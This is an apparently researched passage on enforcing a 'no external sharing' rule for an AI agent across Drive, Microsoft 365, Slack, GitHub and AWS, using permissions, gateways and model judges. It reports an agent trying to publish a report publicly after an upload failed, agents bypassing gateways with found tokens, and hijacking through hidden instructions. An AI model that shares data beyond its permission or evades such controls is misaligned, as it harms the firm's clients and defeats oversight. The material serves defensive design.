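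Many tools have no labels. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026), Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools on remote servers and found that 26.0% had none. One publisher provided 45% of the tools and labelled all of them. Excluding that publisher, 47.2% of tools had no labels. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026), Afsar drew 400 locally run servers at random, 195 of which started. Of their 2,766 tools, 58.8% had no labels, and each server labelled either all of its tools or none. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found no labels on 1,531 of 1,856 tools (82.5%).

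The accuracy of labels is harder to measure than their presence, and the closest figure comes from Yao and colleagues. They paired harmful tools with the applications that might run them, and calculated what would happen if every application asked for approval unless a label called the tool read-only or non-destructive. In 5.4% of pairs, the tool would still run without approval because it had such a label and the server had no check of its own. The share rose to at least 10.6% when they included the tools their program had failed to flag. Some of those labels may have been right, since human reviewers thought the study had counted a few reversible actions as harmful. The figures also don't measure whether "openWorldHint" is accurate.

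Plain-language descriptions have similar problems. Shi, Zhang and colleagues used a language model to compare 19,200 tool descriptions with the code behind them and found a mismatch in 9.93% (*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, 2026). In most of these, the tool did something other than what its description promised, often less, so the share that secretly sent data out would be much smaller. Li, Ma and colleagues compared 10,240 whole servers with their documentation and found substantial differences in about 13% (*Don't believe everything you read*, 2026). One server was advertised as having read-only access to GitHub but contained an undocumented function that could change user information.

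Larkfield can still use labels and descriptions to add tools to the list, but not to remove them, even when a tool is labeled "read-only". A tool that its developer labels "open world" deserves a closer look, and so does one with no label.

### Estimating what is missing

After all this work, the administrator still doesn't know how many operations are missing. Two people can estimate the number by building their lists separately and counting the operations that appear on both. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch, mark and release some fish, then count the marked ones in a second catch.

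Suppose the administrator and a colleague each list operations that could break the intention. After they remove duplicates within each list and check that every entry could cause a breach, the administrator has 30 operations, the colleague has 28, and 21 appear on both lists. Together they have found 30 + 28 − 21 = 37 different operations.

The colleague found 21 of the administrator's 30, or 70%. If the colleague was equally likely to find any other operation, then 28 is about 70% of the total, which makes the total about 40. In general, if the lists contain n₁ and n₂ operations and share m, the estimate is:

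N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m = 30 × 28 / 21 = 40

So about three operations are probably on neither list. If Larkfield's rules block 30 of the 37 known operations, the firm would calculate its coverage as 81%. Using the estimated total of 40, coverage is 75%. With lists this short, the true total could easily be anywhere from 37 to about 44, even if chance is the only source of error.

A more serious problem is that the two people's lists are unlikely to be independent. Both people will notice an operation called "create permission", and both may overlook one that publishes a document's revision. Because the easy operations appear on both lists, the overlap is large and the estimated total is too low. If another ten operations were too obscure for either person to find, the calculation would still give 40, but the real total would be 50 and coverage would be 60%.

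For Android 6, for example, Hu and colleagues compared Bamboo's 2,234 operations with 1,198 from Arcade, an older tool that analyses source code. The two lists had 929 operations in common and contained 2,503 between them, which gives an estimated total of 2,881. Bamboo found almost twice as many operations as Arcade but still missed 269 that Arcade found. The estimate is shaky, though, because Bamboo examined more than twice as many operations as Arcade, and any false entries on its list would raise the total by increasing n₁ without increasing the overlap.

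To reduce shared blind spots, Larkfield could have one person work from the API descriptions and the other from audit logs, permission tables and trials with an outside account. They should also avoid using the same chatbot to draft their lists, since it would probably leave the same operations out of both. Different sources can make the overlap too small and the estimate too high, but this would only send the administrator looking for operations that don't exist, whereas an estimate that is too low would leave real ones open. If both people did work from the same documentation, Larkfield should treat 75% as the most its coverage is likely to be.

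## Comparing what each provider's permissions mean

Larkfield's administrator has a list of operations that could break the intention, and must now express the limits on them in each provider's permission model. The models differ on basics such as who belongs to an organisation and whether access to a folder covers the files inside it. Two rules with the same wording can therefore let different people read different things.

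### Three audiences on five services

We can compare the models by looking for the same three audiences on every service. "Anyone with the link" means anyone who has a file's web address can open it without signing in, but nobody can find it by searching. "People in my organisation" means Larkfield's current employees. "A named outsider" means one chosen person elsewhere, such as a client's engineer, who may read one file.

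In the table, a setting is exact if it lets the same people read the same data. A broader setting gives more people access or exposes more data, and a narrower one excludes some of those people.

| Service | Anyone with the link | People in my organisation | A named outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Drive | Exact: a permission of type "anyone", with search turned off | Broader: type "domain" includes contractors with a Larkfield account | Exact: type "user", with an email address |
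| Microsoft 365 | Exact: an "anonymous" link | Broader: an "organization" link also works for contractors with member accounts | Exact: a "users" link |
| Slack | Exact: a public link to an uploaded file | Broader: a file in a public channel also reaches any guests there | Exact in a direct message; broader in a channel, where a guest can read everything else |
| GitHub | Impossible for a private repository; making it public is broader, because anyone can find it | Narrower: staff need a GitHub account that belongs to the organisation | Broader: an outside collaborator can read the whole repository |
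| Amazon S3 | Exact: a policy that lets anyone read one file but not list the bucket | Narrower: staff need an AWS identity | Impossible by email address; narrower otherwise, because the outsider needs an AWS identity |

Some of the exact cells depend on whether people can find the file by searching. Google Drive controls this with a setting called allowFileDiscovery on permissions for "anyone" or a whole domain. In the older version of the API, the setting is called withLink and has the opposite meaning, so anyone who copies a rule from one version to the other has to swap true and false.

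An outsider without a Google account can open a Drive file only if Larkfield has turned on "visitor sharing". Larkfield could also restrict sharing to a list of trusted domains, but Google then blocks sharing with personal accounts. A client who uses a personal Gmail address would lose access to reports that Larkfield intends to let them read.

None of the five services has an exact setting for "people in my organisation", the audience Larkfield's intention depends on most. The services define an organisation by its accounts, while the director defined set O by employment contracts. A Drive permission for Larkfield's domain therefore wrongly includes contractors, and it also wrongly excludes the surveyors at Larkfield's subsidiary if they have email addresses at their own domain.

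Larkfield can make its rules more consistent by creating a group of current employees, or the nearest equivalent, on each service and filling it from the company's employment records. The rules would then refer to these groups instead of each provider's definition of an organisation. Someone has to keep the five groups up to date, and an accountant with no GitHub account still can't join the one on GitHub.

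### How the permission models differ

The cells in the first table come out differently because the providers attach permissions to different things and combine them in different ways.

| Service | Who counts as inside | Smallest thing a permission usually covers | What inherits access | Can a rule deny access outright? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Drive | Accounts in the organisation's domains | A file | Everything in a folder | No |
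| Microsoft 365 | Accounts in the tenant, which is one organisation's directory | A file | Everything in a folder, unless an item has its own permissions | No |
| Slack | Members of a workspace, or of a group of workspaces under one company | A conversation | Files and messages in the conversation | No |
| GitHub | Members of an organisation account | A repository | Everything in the repository | No |
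| Amazon S3 | Identities in one AWS account | A file | The files that a policy names | Yes, and it overrides every permission |

If a service has no deny rules, a user can do anything that at least one of their permissions allows. For example, if an outsider can open a Drive file both directly and through a group, removing the direct permission still leaves them access through the group. In S3, an administrator can write one rule that denies access to everyone outside the firm's AWS accounts, and that rule still applies if a colleague later carelessly grants an outsider permission.

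Firm-wide settings do part of the same job on the other services. When Larkfield turns external sharing off in Drive, Google applies the restriction to each person, so outsiders in one of Larkfield's own groups can't open files that staff share with the group. But Larkfield needs an exception for finished reports, and the setting doesn't distinguish reports from other files. As a workaround, Google suggests creating an organisational unit with no members, turning external sharing on for it, and assigning a shared drive to it. The exception "clients may read reports that Larkfield has issued to them" then becomes "outsiders may read what someone puts in this drive". An engineer who saved a draft there would make it shareable, and the setting wouldn't keep one client's report from another client.

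Inheritance has become stricter in Drive. Google's *Manage folders with limited and expansive access* explains that anyone with access to a folder has at least the same access to everything inside it, unless someone marks a subfolder as having limited access. The change began to reach customers in September 2025, according to *22 September 2025* (2025), a notice from AODocs, a company that makes software for Drive. Suppose a Larkfield engineer puts a costs spreadsheet in a folder that a client can open. If the administrator's script tries to remove the client's permission from the spreadsheet, Google's API now returns an error, because the permission belongs to the folder. The script has to move the file instead. In Microsoft 365, by contrast, a program that shares an item for the first time can ask to remove all the item's existing permissions.

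A rule at a gateway can use only the information in the call, and the calls differ in how much they reveal:

- **Google Drive:** creating a permission requires the type of recipient and, for a person or group, an email address. A group's address doesn't show whether the group has outside members.
- **Microsoft 365:** Microsoft's createLink call states the audience, but its documented arguments have no place for the names of the people in a "users" link. A separate operation adds them.
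- **Slack:** the operation that makes a file public takes only an access token and the file, as Slack's *files.sharedPublicURL method* shows. The result is always public, so a rule can block the operation by name.
- **GitHub:** adding a collaborator requires a user name, which doesn't reveal who employs that person.
- **Amazon S3:** a program that changes who can open a bucket sends a whole new policy as one argument, and the gateway has to work out what the policy allows.

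Posting a file in a Slack channel is harder to judge than making it public, because the call names the channel but not its members, who are the audience. Slack's *remote files app guidelines* recommend checking members against a file's access list only in channels with fewer than about 50 people, since the check can be slow in large ones. Larkfield's company-wide channel has 200 members. Membership also affects what the agent can read, because Slack's *files:read scope* covers files in every conversation that someone has added the app to. Inviting the agent to a channel therefore gives it more to read without changing its token.

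The services also have different defaults. According to Slack's *Manage public file sharing*, anyone in the organisation can share files in conversations, and it is up to the customer to restrict who can create external links. Links that a program creates in Microsoft 365 don't expire unless the organisation has set an expiry policy. A new S3 bucket blocks public access until someone changes its settings. A rule such as "block changes to public access" would therefore protect most new buckets but not affect a Microsoft 365 link that someone made two years ago.

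### Several smallest permissions for one task

Before writing rules for individual calls, the administrator has to choose which permissions to give the agent's access tokens. The usual advice is least privilege, meaning the smallest set of permissions that lets the agent do its job. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) tests whether such a set exists, using the tables in which Google and Microsoft list the permissions that allow each operation.

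Google's tables cover 517 APIs and 23,852 operations. Of the 23,603 operations that list at least one scope, 46.0% accept any one of several scopes, and one operation accepts any of 73. Microsoft's table covers 919 permissions for Graph, its main API, and has 22,305 entries for the endpoints they open. Xu treated Graph's three kinds of access separately because a permission that an app uses for an employee differs from one it uses for itself or for a personal account.

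Let M(s) be the set of operations that permission s allows. A set of permissions G then allows

A(G) = the union of M(s) for every s in G

A set of permissions G is sufficient for a task T if T ⊆ A(G), where A(G) is the set of operations G allows. A sufficient set is minimal if no other sufficient set allows only a proper subset of A(G). Suppose a task needs operation *a*, one permission allows *a* and *b*, another allows *a* and *c*, and no permission allows *a* alone. Both permissions are sufficient and minimal, and neither allows everything the other does, so the task has two right answers.

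There is no public record of what deployed agents request from these APIs, so Xu generated tasks from the tables. One kind of Google task consisted of all the operations on one type of object, for types with 2 to 25 operations. Another kind consisted of two, three or five operations chosen at random from a single API. For Graph, Xu grouped endpoints whose addresses began with the same two parts and kept groups of 2 to 12 endpoints. A program then found every minimal set for each task.

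| Tasks | Number | Share with no single smallest set |
|---|---|---|
| Graph, on behalf of an employee | 493 | 29.8% |
| Graph, app acting on its own behalf | 450 | 30.7% |
| Graph, personal accounts | 24 | 33.3% |
| Google, all operations on one type of object | 2,822 | 3.2% |
| Google, random operations | 25,020 | 3.4–4.0% |

Minimal permission sets for the same task can differ widely in what they allow. An app that edits messages in a Microsoft Teams channel can use a minimal set that allows 6 operations or one that allows 265. For reading details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, one minimal scope allows 286 operations, of which 144 change something. The other, a read-only scope for the whole cloud platform, allows 565 operations, but only 61 of them count as changes. An administrator might prefer the first to limit leaks or the second to limit damage.

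Xu compared the answers on four measures of risk: the number of operations, the number that change something, the number of services within reach, and whether the permissions include administrative powers. Two of the measures ranked the answers in opposite orders for 28.7% of competing pairs at Google, and for 15.7–23.4% in the two main kinds of Graph access. Microsoft gives almost every permission a privilege level from 1 to 4, but 67.4% and 74.4% of the competing pairs in those two kinds of access had the same level, so the levels often can't rank them either. In one such pair, both at level 4, one answer allowed 355 endpoints and the other 11. The scale is coarse in general, since it also gave equal levels to about 61% of pairs in which one set contained the other.

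Language models are good at avoiding excess permissions but less consistent about which minimal set they choose. Xu gave six leading models 285 Graph tasks, each with both minimal and larger permission sets to choose from. The models chose a minimal set in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. But in 22.1% of decisions, they chose a set when another option was at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. A benchmark that checked only for excess permissions would have scored nearly all of those choices as fully correct.

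These percentages describe the providers' tables, and real agents may face such choices more or less often. The affected Google tasks are also less varied than their number suggests, because the 90 about one type of object share only 24 distinct sets of competing answers. But however common such tasks are, two people could each translate "give the agent only the access it needs" into Graph permissions, follow the instruction perfectly and produce different rules.

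Larkfield's intention can help it choose between them. None of Xu's four measures counts the operations that could share data with outsiders, but the administrator already has a list of those, the set F. Among the minimal sets, Larkfield could choose the one whose A(G) has the fewest operations in common with F. It would then prefer a set that allows 40 operations, one of which can share a file, to a set that allows 10, three of which can. If two sets tie, the administrator can show the director both sets and what each allows.

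### Permissions that ignore the arguments

Even the smallest permission can be too broad, because it applies whatever arguments the agent puts in a call. The main objection to scopes in *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is that a scope names an operator, such as "transfer", when the user has authorised the operator together with its operands, such as "transfer $100 to Bob". A bank that uses OAuth can check only whether the agent may make transfers. If an attacker's hidden instructions cause the agent to send $5,000 to someone else, the token permits that transfer too.

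Sharma and colleagues give three reasons why defining finer scopes, such as "transfer up to $500", won't work. Each additional argument multiplies the number of scopes, amounts have to be split into arbitrary ranges, and some values don't exist until the task is under way. If the task is "pay a quarter of my Citi balance from my Chase account", nobody can write the amount into a scope until the agent has looked up the balance.

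Rich Authorization Requests, an extension to OAuth, goes further than scopes by letting a program request permission for particular values. Sharma and colleagues accept that it narrows the gap but object that somebody has to know every value at the time of approval. The extension also cannot represent a task that spans several calls, so the user would have to approve each call separately. Of the 100 tasks the researchers tested, 26 needed at least five calls, and people who face that many requests tend to turn on automatic approval.

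Their alternative, PAuth, treats the user's written task as the permission. The user signs the text, and each service has a language model turn it into a short program in a restricted form of Python. Ordinary software then uses that program to work out which calls and arguments the service should expect. In the Citi example, Chase expects a payment of the balance divided by four. Citi signs the balance it returns, so the agent can't invent a different one. If the balance is $1,200, Chase accepts a $300 payment to Citi and asks the user about a $301 one.

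To test the system, Sharma and colleagues built AuthBench from an existing set of tasks for studying attacks on agents and added five shopping tasks. AuthBench has 100 tasks and 634 calls that depart from those tasks, for example by changing a recipient or skipping a condition.

| Wording of the tasks | Completed without asking the user | Departing calls stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71 of 100 | 634 of 634 |
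| Rewritten to state every detail | 100 of 100 | 634 of 634 |

"Stopped" here means the system asked the user for approval, so the result depends partly on the user refusing. The other 29 original tasks left out a detail or relied on information found elsewhere, as in "add her to the necessary channels". The perfect score therefore applies to requests that are more precise than people usually write, and the researchers did the rewriting themselves. PAuth also needs every participating service, or a trusted program in front of it, to run the checks and read the task text.

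A more basic limit for Larkfield is that PAuth checks whether the agent does what the user asked, but not whether the user should have asked. If an engineer tells the agent to send client costs to a supplier, PAuth allows the call because it matches the task. Sharma and colleagues make the same distinction when they describe PAuth as a separate layer from the standing rules that an administrator writes. "No external sharing" is a standing rule, so PAuth could stop a hijacked agent from breaking it, but not an employee who tells the agent to break it.

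Their objections to finer scopes are also weaker for an intention like Larkfield's. A payment can be for any amount, but a sharing rule mostly needs to distinguish a few audiences, such as the public, the organisation and named outsiders. Microsoft could offer one permission for editing files and another for sharing them inside the organisation, without needing a scope for every email address. Larkfield could then give its agent a token with both permissions but not external sharing, so a mistake at the gateway would do much less harm.

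Evidence from existing apps supports refining scopes in this way. In *OAuthHub*, Li, Tian and Jin (2026) examined 62 apps that use Google's OAuth APIs and judged that 50 (81%) requested more data than their features needed. They inferred each app's needs from its description, so some of those judgements may be wrong. Often the developer had no narrower option. For example, an app that collects travel plans from flight confirmations has to request access to every email in a Gmail account. Providers can add narrower options, as Google did with a calendar scope that reveals only when someone is free or busy.

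Providers are slow to introduce finer scopes because they have to keep old apps working, sometimes for years after a new scope appears. Finer scopes can also be too specific to suit every app, since one needs receipts and another needs hotel bookings. Xu's results suggest that an easy place to start is the 41.3–66.9% of competing pairs where the provider could remove the conflict by adding one permission between a broad one and a narrow one in an area it already covers. The provider could find these pairs from its own tables.

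### Access rules on three clouds

S3 is part of AWS, which also rents out servers, databases and other computing resources. Many firms use more than one of AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. The three offer similar services, so it would be reasonable to expect their access rules to translate more easily than Slack's and GitHub's.

The basic parts of AWS, Azure and Google Cloud permissions look similar. *A Formal Approach for the Identification of Authorization Policy Conflicts* (Zahoor, Ikram and colleagues, 2022) compares them. An AWS rule has an effect (allow or deny), a principal, an action and a resource, and administrators can attach it to a single user or a group. An Azure role has a list of actions, a list of "not actions" and the places where the role applies. A Google Cloud policy links members to roles, and each role is a bundle of permissions. Members can include a whole domain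 or "all users", which means anyone on the internet.

"Deny" and "not actions" have different effects, though they look equivalent. Suppose Larkfield wants engineers to manage storage without making it public, and one engineer has a second role that includes publishing.

| Cloud | First rule | Result when a second role allows publishing |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Denies publishing | Refused, because a deny overrides every permission |
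| Azure | Allows all storage actions, with publishing under "not actions" | Allowed, because "not actions" only shortens the list in its own role |
| Google Cloud | Grants a role without publishing | Allowed, because roles add up |

The Azure rule passes any test that involves only the first role, so the administrator could easily believe the translation was exact. Google Cloud now has separate deny rules that could produce the AWS result, and AWS also has organisation-wide limits on what its accounts can allow.

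Inheritance adds another difference. *Model Checking Access Control Policies* (Gouglidis, Kagia and Hu, 2023) describes how Google Cloud arranges resources in a tree, with an organisation at the top, then folders, projects and individual resources. Each level inherits all the permissions from the levels above and adds its own. In one example, Bob is an editor for a project and Alice can only publish messages to one topic inside it. Bob can also edit the topic, but the topic's own policy doesn't list him, so a translator that read only that policy would miss his access. If an administrator moves a project to another folder, the project loses the permissions it inherited from the old folder and gains those of the new one.

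Verdet, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2023) ran into the same problem in *Exploring Security Practices in Infrastructure as Code* when they tried to compare security practices across the three clouds. They studied 812 public GitHub projects that used Terraform, a tool that sets up cloud resources from text files. A scanner checked each project against rules that matched recognised industry standards. There were 121 rules for AWS, 84 for Azure and 82 for Google Cloud. The researchers concluded that the rules had no one-to-one mapping between clouds. They gave this as a reason for their method and didn't measure how many rules had an equivalent on another cloud.

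AWS had 35 rules about encrypting stored data and Google Cloud had 12, partly because Google encrypts most data by default and leaves customers less to configure. Mapping all 35 AWS rules to Google Cloud would fail partly because some of the resulting rules would have nothing to control. The shorter list does not mean that Google's customers had weaker protection.

Verdet and colleagues therefore sorted the rules into eight categories, such as "access policy" and "encryption at rest", and compared the clouds by category. This gave them a common scale but hid differences between individual rules. Azure projects passed 78.7% of the access policy checks overall, but only 1 of 236 checks for the rule against public access to storage accounts. For a firm concerned about external sharing, that one rule would matter more than the category's average.

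### What a common policy language leaves out

With a common language, Larkfield could write "no external sharing" once and let software produce the rules for every provider. Existing attempts give up different things to achieve this.

One approach is to offer a few broad roles that every provider can support. Zahoor and colleagues discuss RightScale, a service that managed several clouds through roles such as "admin", "actor" and "observer". These are easy to understand, but a user who needs permission for one action may receive a role that also permits others. Adding narrower roles gives finer control, but with several clouds the roles can eventually outnumber the users.

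Terraform takes nearly the opposite approach. It uses one syntax for all clouds but separate resource types for each, so it can express settings particular to one provider, but an administrator has to write the AWS and Azure versions separately. Policy engines such as Open Policy Agent have the same limitation. They can evaluate rules about any service, but they have no built-in way to recognize that a Slack guest and a GitHub outside collaborator might be the same client.

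Zahoor and colleagues' system translates rules from all three clouds into a logic for reasoning about actions over time. It treats a user's name or role as one more attribute of the request, so it can represent both AWS rules for individual users and Azure roles. Software can then search the combined rules for conflicts. This keeps more of the original meaning than a short list of roles does. But the logic can't determine whether permission to "view" a bucket on one cloud matches permission to "list" it on another, so someone has to judge each pair, and a mistake could hide a real conflict or create a false one.

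An accurate description in a common format can also omit important information. Xu tried to repeat the study of minimal permissions with 1,263 API descriptions in the OpenAPI format and found no task with several competing answers. The conflicts disappeared because the security field in those descriptions mostly records how a program proves its identity, not how much each permission allows. Larkfield could load all those descriptions into one tool and still not know which permissions let the agent share a file.

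A smaller common layer would probably suit Larkfield better. The administrator could leave each provider's rules in their own language and standardise only the facts the intention concerns, which are who could read which data after a call. A short program for each service would work these out from the call. For a new GitHub collaborator it would report one person and a whole repository, and for a Slack post, the channel's current members. When it couldn't identify the audience, as with a Microsoft "users" link that has no names yet, it would report "unknown", and the gateway could hold the call until someone supplied the names.

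## Choosing where to enforce and whether to list what is allowed or forbidden

Larkfield's gateway can hold a request to create a Microsoft 365 link with no named recipients, but only if the request goes through the gateway. When an engineer creates the same link in a browser, the request goes straight to Microsoft. The administrator therefore has to choose where to enforce each rule. They also have to decide what happens to operations that no rule mentions.

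### Five places to put a rule

| Place | Information it can use | What gets past it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation-wide limit inside the provider | Who is asking, for which resource, from which account or network | Anything in a service the limit doesn't support | A separate design for each provider, and mistakes that affect everyone |
| Scopes of the access token | The kind of operation | Harmful arguments to a permitted operation; programs with other tokens | Over-blocking where scopes are broad |
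| Gateway in front of the tools | The user's identity, the tool's name and the arguments | Staff in a browser; agent calls sent directly to an API | Another program to run, with rules for every tool |
| Model that judges each call | The call, the user's request and sometimes the conversation | Calls it misjudges or never receives | Tokens and delay on each call |
| The agent's own instructions | Everything the agent has read | Anything the agent does after misreading or ignoring them | Almost nothing |

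Larkfield's director has already written "no external sharing" into the agent's instructions, but *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) suggests that a firm can't rely on instructions alone. It scored agents on retail and airline tasks, first on whether they completed the task and then on whether they also followed the required procedure. On the retail tasks, GPT-5's success rate fell from 79% to 58% under the stricter score, and a Mistral model's fell from 68% to 16%. The breaches included misstating a policy as well as taking forbidden actions, and newer models may do better. Instructions are still worth having, because an agent that stops at the first refusal is less likely to find a gap in the other rules.

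Token scopes are too coarse to allow saving a file but block sharing it. However, the provider checks them on every request made with the token, so they still apply if the agent bypasses the gateway.

### Limits inside the provider

AWS can set a limit that closely matches Larkfield's intention across an organisation, which is a group of a customer's AWS accounts. Resource control policies (RCPs), introduced in November 2024, cap what anyone can do with the resources in those accounts. AWS (2024) gives the example of a rule that "no principal outside my organization" may open the organisation's S3 buckets, whatever an individual bucket's policy allows.

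Larkfield could adapt a rule that AWS published for encryption keys. The main part would look like this:

```
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Principal": "*",
  "Action": "s3:*",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringNotEqualsIfExists":
      {"aws:PrincipalOrgID": "larkfield-org-id"},
    "BoolIfExists":
      {"aws:PrincipalIsAWSService": "false"}
  }
}
```

The first four lines refuse every S3 operation by anyone on any file. The two conditions then limit the refusal to requests from outside Larkfield's organisation that don't come from one of AWS's own services. "IfExists" makes a condition count as met when the request lacks the attribute, so the rule also refuses an anonymous visitor, who belongs to no organisation. In Cedar, by contrast, the engine would ignore a "forbid" rule if the attribute were missing.

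AWS applies a resource control policy (RCP) whenever someone tries to read a file, so the rule holds no matter which operation gave an outsider permission, even if the administrator didn't know about that operation. An RCP can't grant access, so a request succeeds only if both the RCPs and an ordinary permission allow it.

The rule misses two of the routes on Larkfield's list. A signed download link carries the identity of the person who signed it, so AWS treats an outsider who uses the link as an insider. Adding a condition on the network address would stop most such requests. The second route is copying data out. Larkfield's RCP doesn't apply to a competitor's bucket, so it can't stop the agent from uploading a file there. AWS's *Perimeter overview* recommends service control policies to prevent this, because they limit what an organisation's own users can do and can refuse requests for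 resources outside it.

AWS's *Resource control policies (RCPs)* also lists several exclusions, including resources in the management account, which is the account that runs the organisation. If Larkfield kept everything in one AWS account and created an organisation from it, that account would become the management account and the rule would protect nothing. The buckets have to be in a member account for the rule to apply to them.

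RCPs also don't restrict service-linked roles, the identities that some AWS services use to act on a customer's behalf. They don't cover AWS managed keys either, the encryption keys that AWS creates and controls for customers. For keys that customers manage themselves, an RCP can't block the operation "kms:RetireGrant", even if the rule uses "kms:*".

Only some services support RCPs. The first five were S3 and the services for temporary credentials, encryption keys, message queues and stored secrets. AWS added two more in June 2025 (AWS, 2025) and another two in January 2026 (AWS, 2026). It then announced support for the database service DynamoDB in February and for console sign-in in June. By July 2026 the AWS guide listed 25 services. *AWS RCP Support by Service*, a page from the cloud security company Native, counted 44 entries in August, and by October AWS listed 62 in the guide for its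 European cloud. Some of the growth comes from counting parts of a product separately, as with Cognito, which went from one entry to two.

Announcements are a poor way to follow this list, since Native could date only 12 of the 44 entries from them. Even in October the list didn't include SNS, which sends notifications, so no RCP can override an SNS topic's own policy if it lets another company subscribe. A rule written for S3 doesn't protect a newly supported service because, according to Native, each service needs its own statement.

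AWS does not charge extra for RCPs, but a mistake in one can stop work across the organisation. For example, if Larkfield left out the exception for AWS services, AWS could no longer write audit logs to the firm's buckets. AWS recommends trying an RCP on a test account first, then extending it gradually while checking the logs for refusals. Its Access Analyzer tool can show which existing outside access a rule would affect.

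In Google Drive, the nearest equivalent is the firm-wide external sharing setting, which covers only Drive and can't distinguish a finished report from a draft. Google Cloud also has access policies for its Agent Gateway, which controls communication between agents and their tools, servers and other agents. Google's *Driving Developer Excellence* describes the gateway as a single default-deny enforcement point. An RCP restricts everyone who tries to use a resource, but these policies restrict only agents whose traffic passes through the gateway, so they don't apply to an outsider who opens a Drive link in a browser.

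### How a gateway decides

AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a gateway that Larkfield could put in front of all five services. Administrators can write its rules in Cedar or describe them in English for software to translate. When the agent wants to create a sharing link, the process is as follows:

1. The agent asks which tools are available. The gateway leaves out any tool that the rules would always refuse, so the model doesn't learn about it.
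2. The agent sends a tool call, and the gateway intercepts it before it reaches the tool.
3. The gateway gives the policy engine the user's identity, the tool's name and the arguments. The identity comes from a signed token that the model can't alter, but the model writes the arguments.
4. The engine applies Cedar's usual test: at least one "permit" rule must match and no "forbid" rule may. Otherwise it refuses the call.
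5. The gateway carries out that decision and logs it.

Because of the default refusal in step 4, Larkfield can write its link rule as a "permit":

```
permit (
    principal,
    action == AgentCore::Action::"M365__create_sharing_link",
    resource
)
when {
    context.input has scope &&
    context.input.scope == "organization"
};
```

If the agent leaves out the "scope" argument, this rule doesn't match and the engine refuses the call. The earlier "forbid" rule could let the same call through. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* warns that an "unless" clause on a "forbid" rule only exempts calls from that rule and doesn't grant permission.

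Policy authors can easily undo default deny without noticing. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors*, a repost of an AWS tutorial, starts with a broad "permit" rule for the gateway's tools and then forbids certain users from using one of them. The engine still denies by default, but in practice it refuses only what someone has thought to forbid.

The main limit, as AWS notes, is that enforcement covers only tool traffic routed through the gateway. If Larkfield's agent can run shell commands and finds a Slack token on the same computer, it can call Slack directly. Storing the tokens only at the gateway would prevent this. Larkfield's 200 staff can also share through their browsers, so Larkfield still needs each provider's own sharing settings.

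### A model as the judge

In Google's semantic governance system, an administrator writes constraints in ordinary language and a language model applies them to each tool call. Google Cloud's example is a constraint against automatically processing refunds above $75.

The Agent Gateway intercepts the response from the agent's model before it reaches the agent. It sends any proposed tool calls to a policy engine, along with the user's prompt, the conversation, the list of tools and the constraints. The engine's model checks whether each call fits the user's request and complies with the constraints. If a call fails either check, the engine replaces it with a denial message.

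Larkfield could use its second draft of "no external sharing" almost unchanged. A judge could also recognise that a calendar invitation titled "Harbour bridge: failed weld tests" reveals a client's secret, which no rule about recipients and file types would detect.

According to Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies*, the engine doesn't support streamed responses and checks only requests whose web address matches a pattern the administrator has set. If Larkfield switched to a model provider with a different address and nobody updated the pattern, the engine wouldn't check those requests. A setting called "failOpen" determines whether requests continue when the engine doesn't respond, and Google's example sets it to false.

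Checking calls with a model also takes tokens and time. In Google's sample log, one check uses 1,859 tokens, so checking 500 calls a day would use about 930,000. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) puts a check in code at microseconds and a check by a model at seconds.

Google's documentation gives no error rates, but Anthropic has published some for a similar judge in its coding agent, Claude Code. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. A fast first check errs towards blocking, and a slower one reconsiders whatever the first flags.

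| Test of both checks together | Cases | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calls by Anthropic staff | 10,000 | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | 17% missed |
| Artificial attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |

At these rates, Larkfield would have about two of its 500 daily calls wrongly blocked. The 17% is rough because it represents only about nine missed actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. The same could happen at Larkfield if an engineer told the agent to "get this to the client today" and the agent created a public link.

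A person reviewing the same commands might do much worse than the judge. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission prompts. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, while the judge blocked 89%. People became less careful as a session went on, blocking about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. However, this was a test environment, and they might have paid more attention to their own projects.

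Anthropic also describes an internal case much like Larkfield's problem. After an upload to a company drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and the judge blocked it.

Other judges err heavily in the opposite direction. For *PROBE* (2026), two of its authors labelled about 200 cases under four policies that needed judgement. They marked 20% of the cases as violations, while the model judge marked 77%. The judge missed only four violations, but 121 of its alarms were false, roughly three-quarters of the total. Larkfield would need to measure its own judge on its own cases before relying on either set of figures.

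It also makes sense to send the judge only the questions that need judgement. *Not Self-Decidable* describes a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgement, but checking the deadline takes only arithmetic. Similarly, Larkfield can use code to check whether an address is on a client list and leave the judge to assess whether a title reveals a test result. But as Ravindran and Deochake point out, a set of rules that gives the same answer every time can still be incomplete.

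### One new operation, four kinds of rule

Suppose Slack adds an operation called "channels.publish", which turns a channel into a public web page. The agent's token permits it, and a new tool for it appears on the gateway. Rules "fail open" if they allow an unfamiliar operation and "fail closed" if they block it.

| Kind of rule | Example | What happens to "channels.publish" |
|---|---|---|
| List of forbidden operations | Forbid making a file public, inviting a guest and 28 others | Fails open, because no rule names it |
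| List of allowed operations | Allow posting a message and reading a channel | Fails closed |
| Wildcard that allows | Allow "channels.*" | Fails open |
| Wildcard that forbids | Forbid "\*share\*" | Fails open, because the name doesn't contain "share" |
| Wildcard that forbids | Forbid "\*publish\*" | Fails closed, because the name happens to match |
| Test of the result that forbids | Forbid a call if its audience includes an outsider | Fails open if the gateway can't work out the audience |
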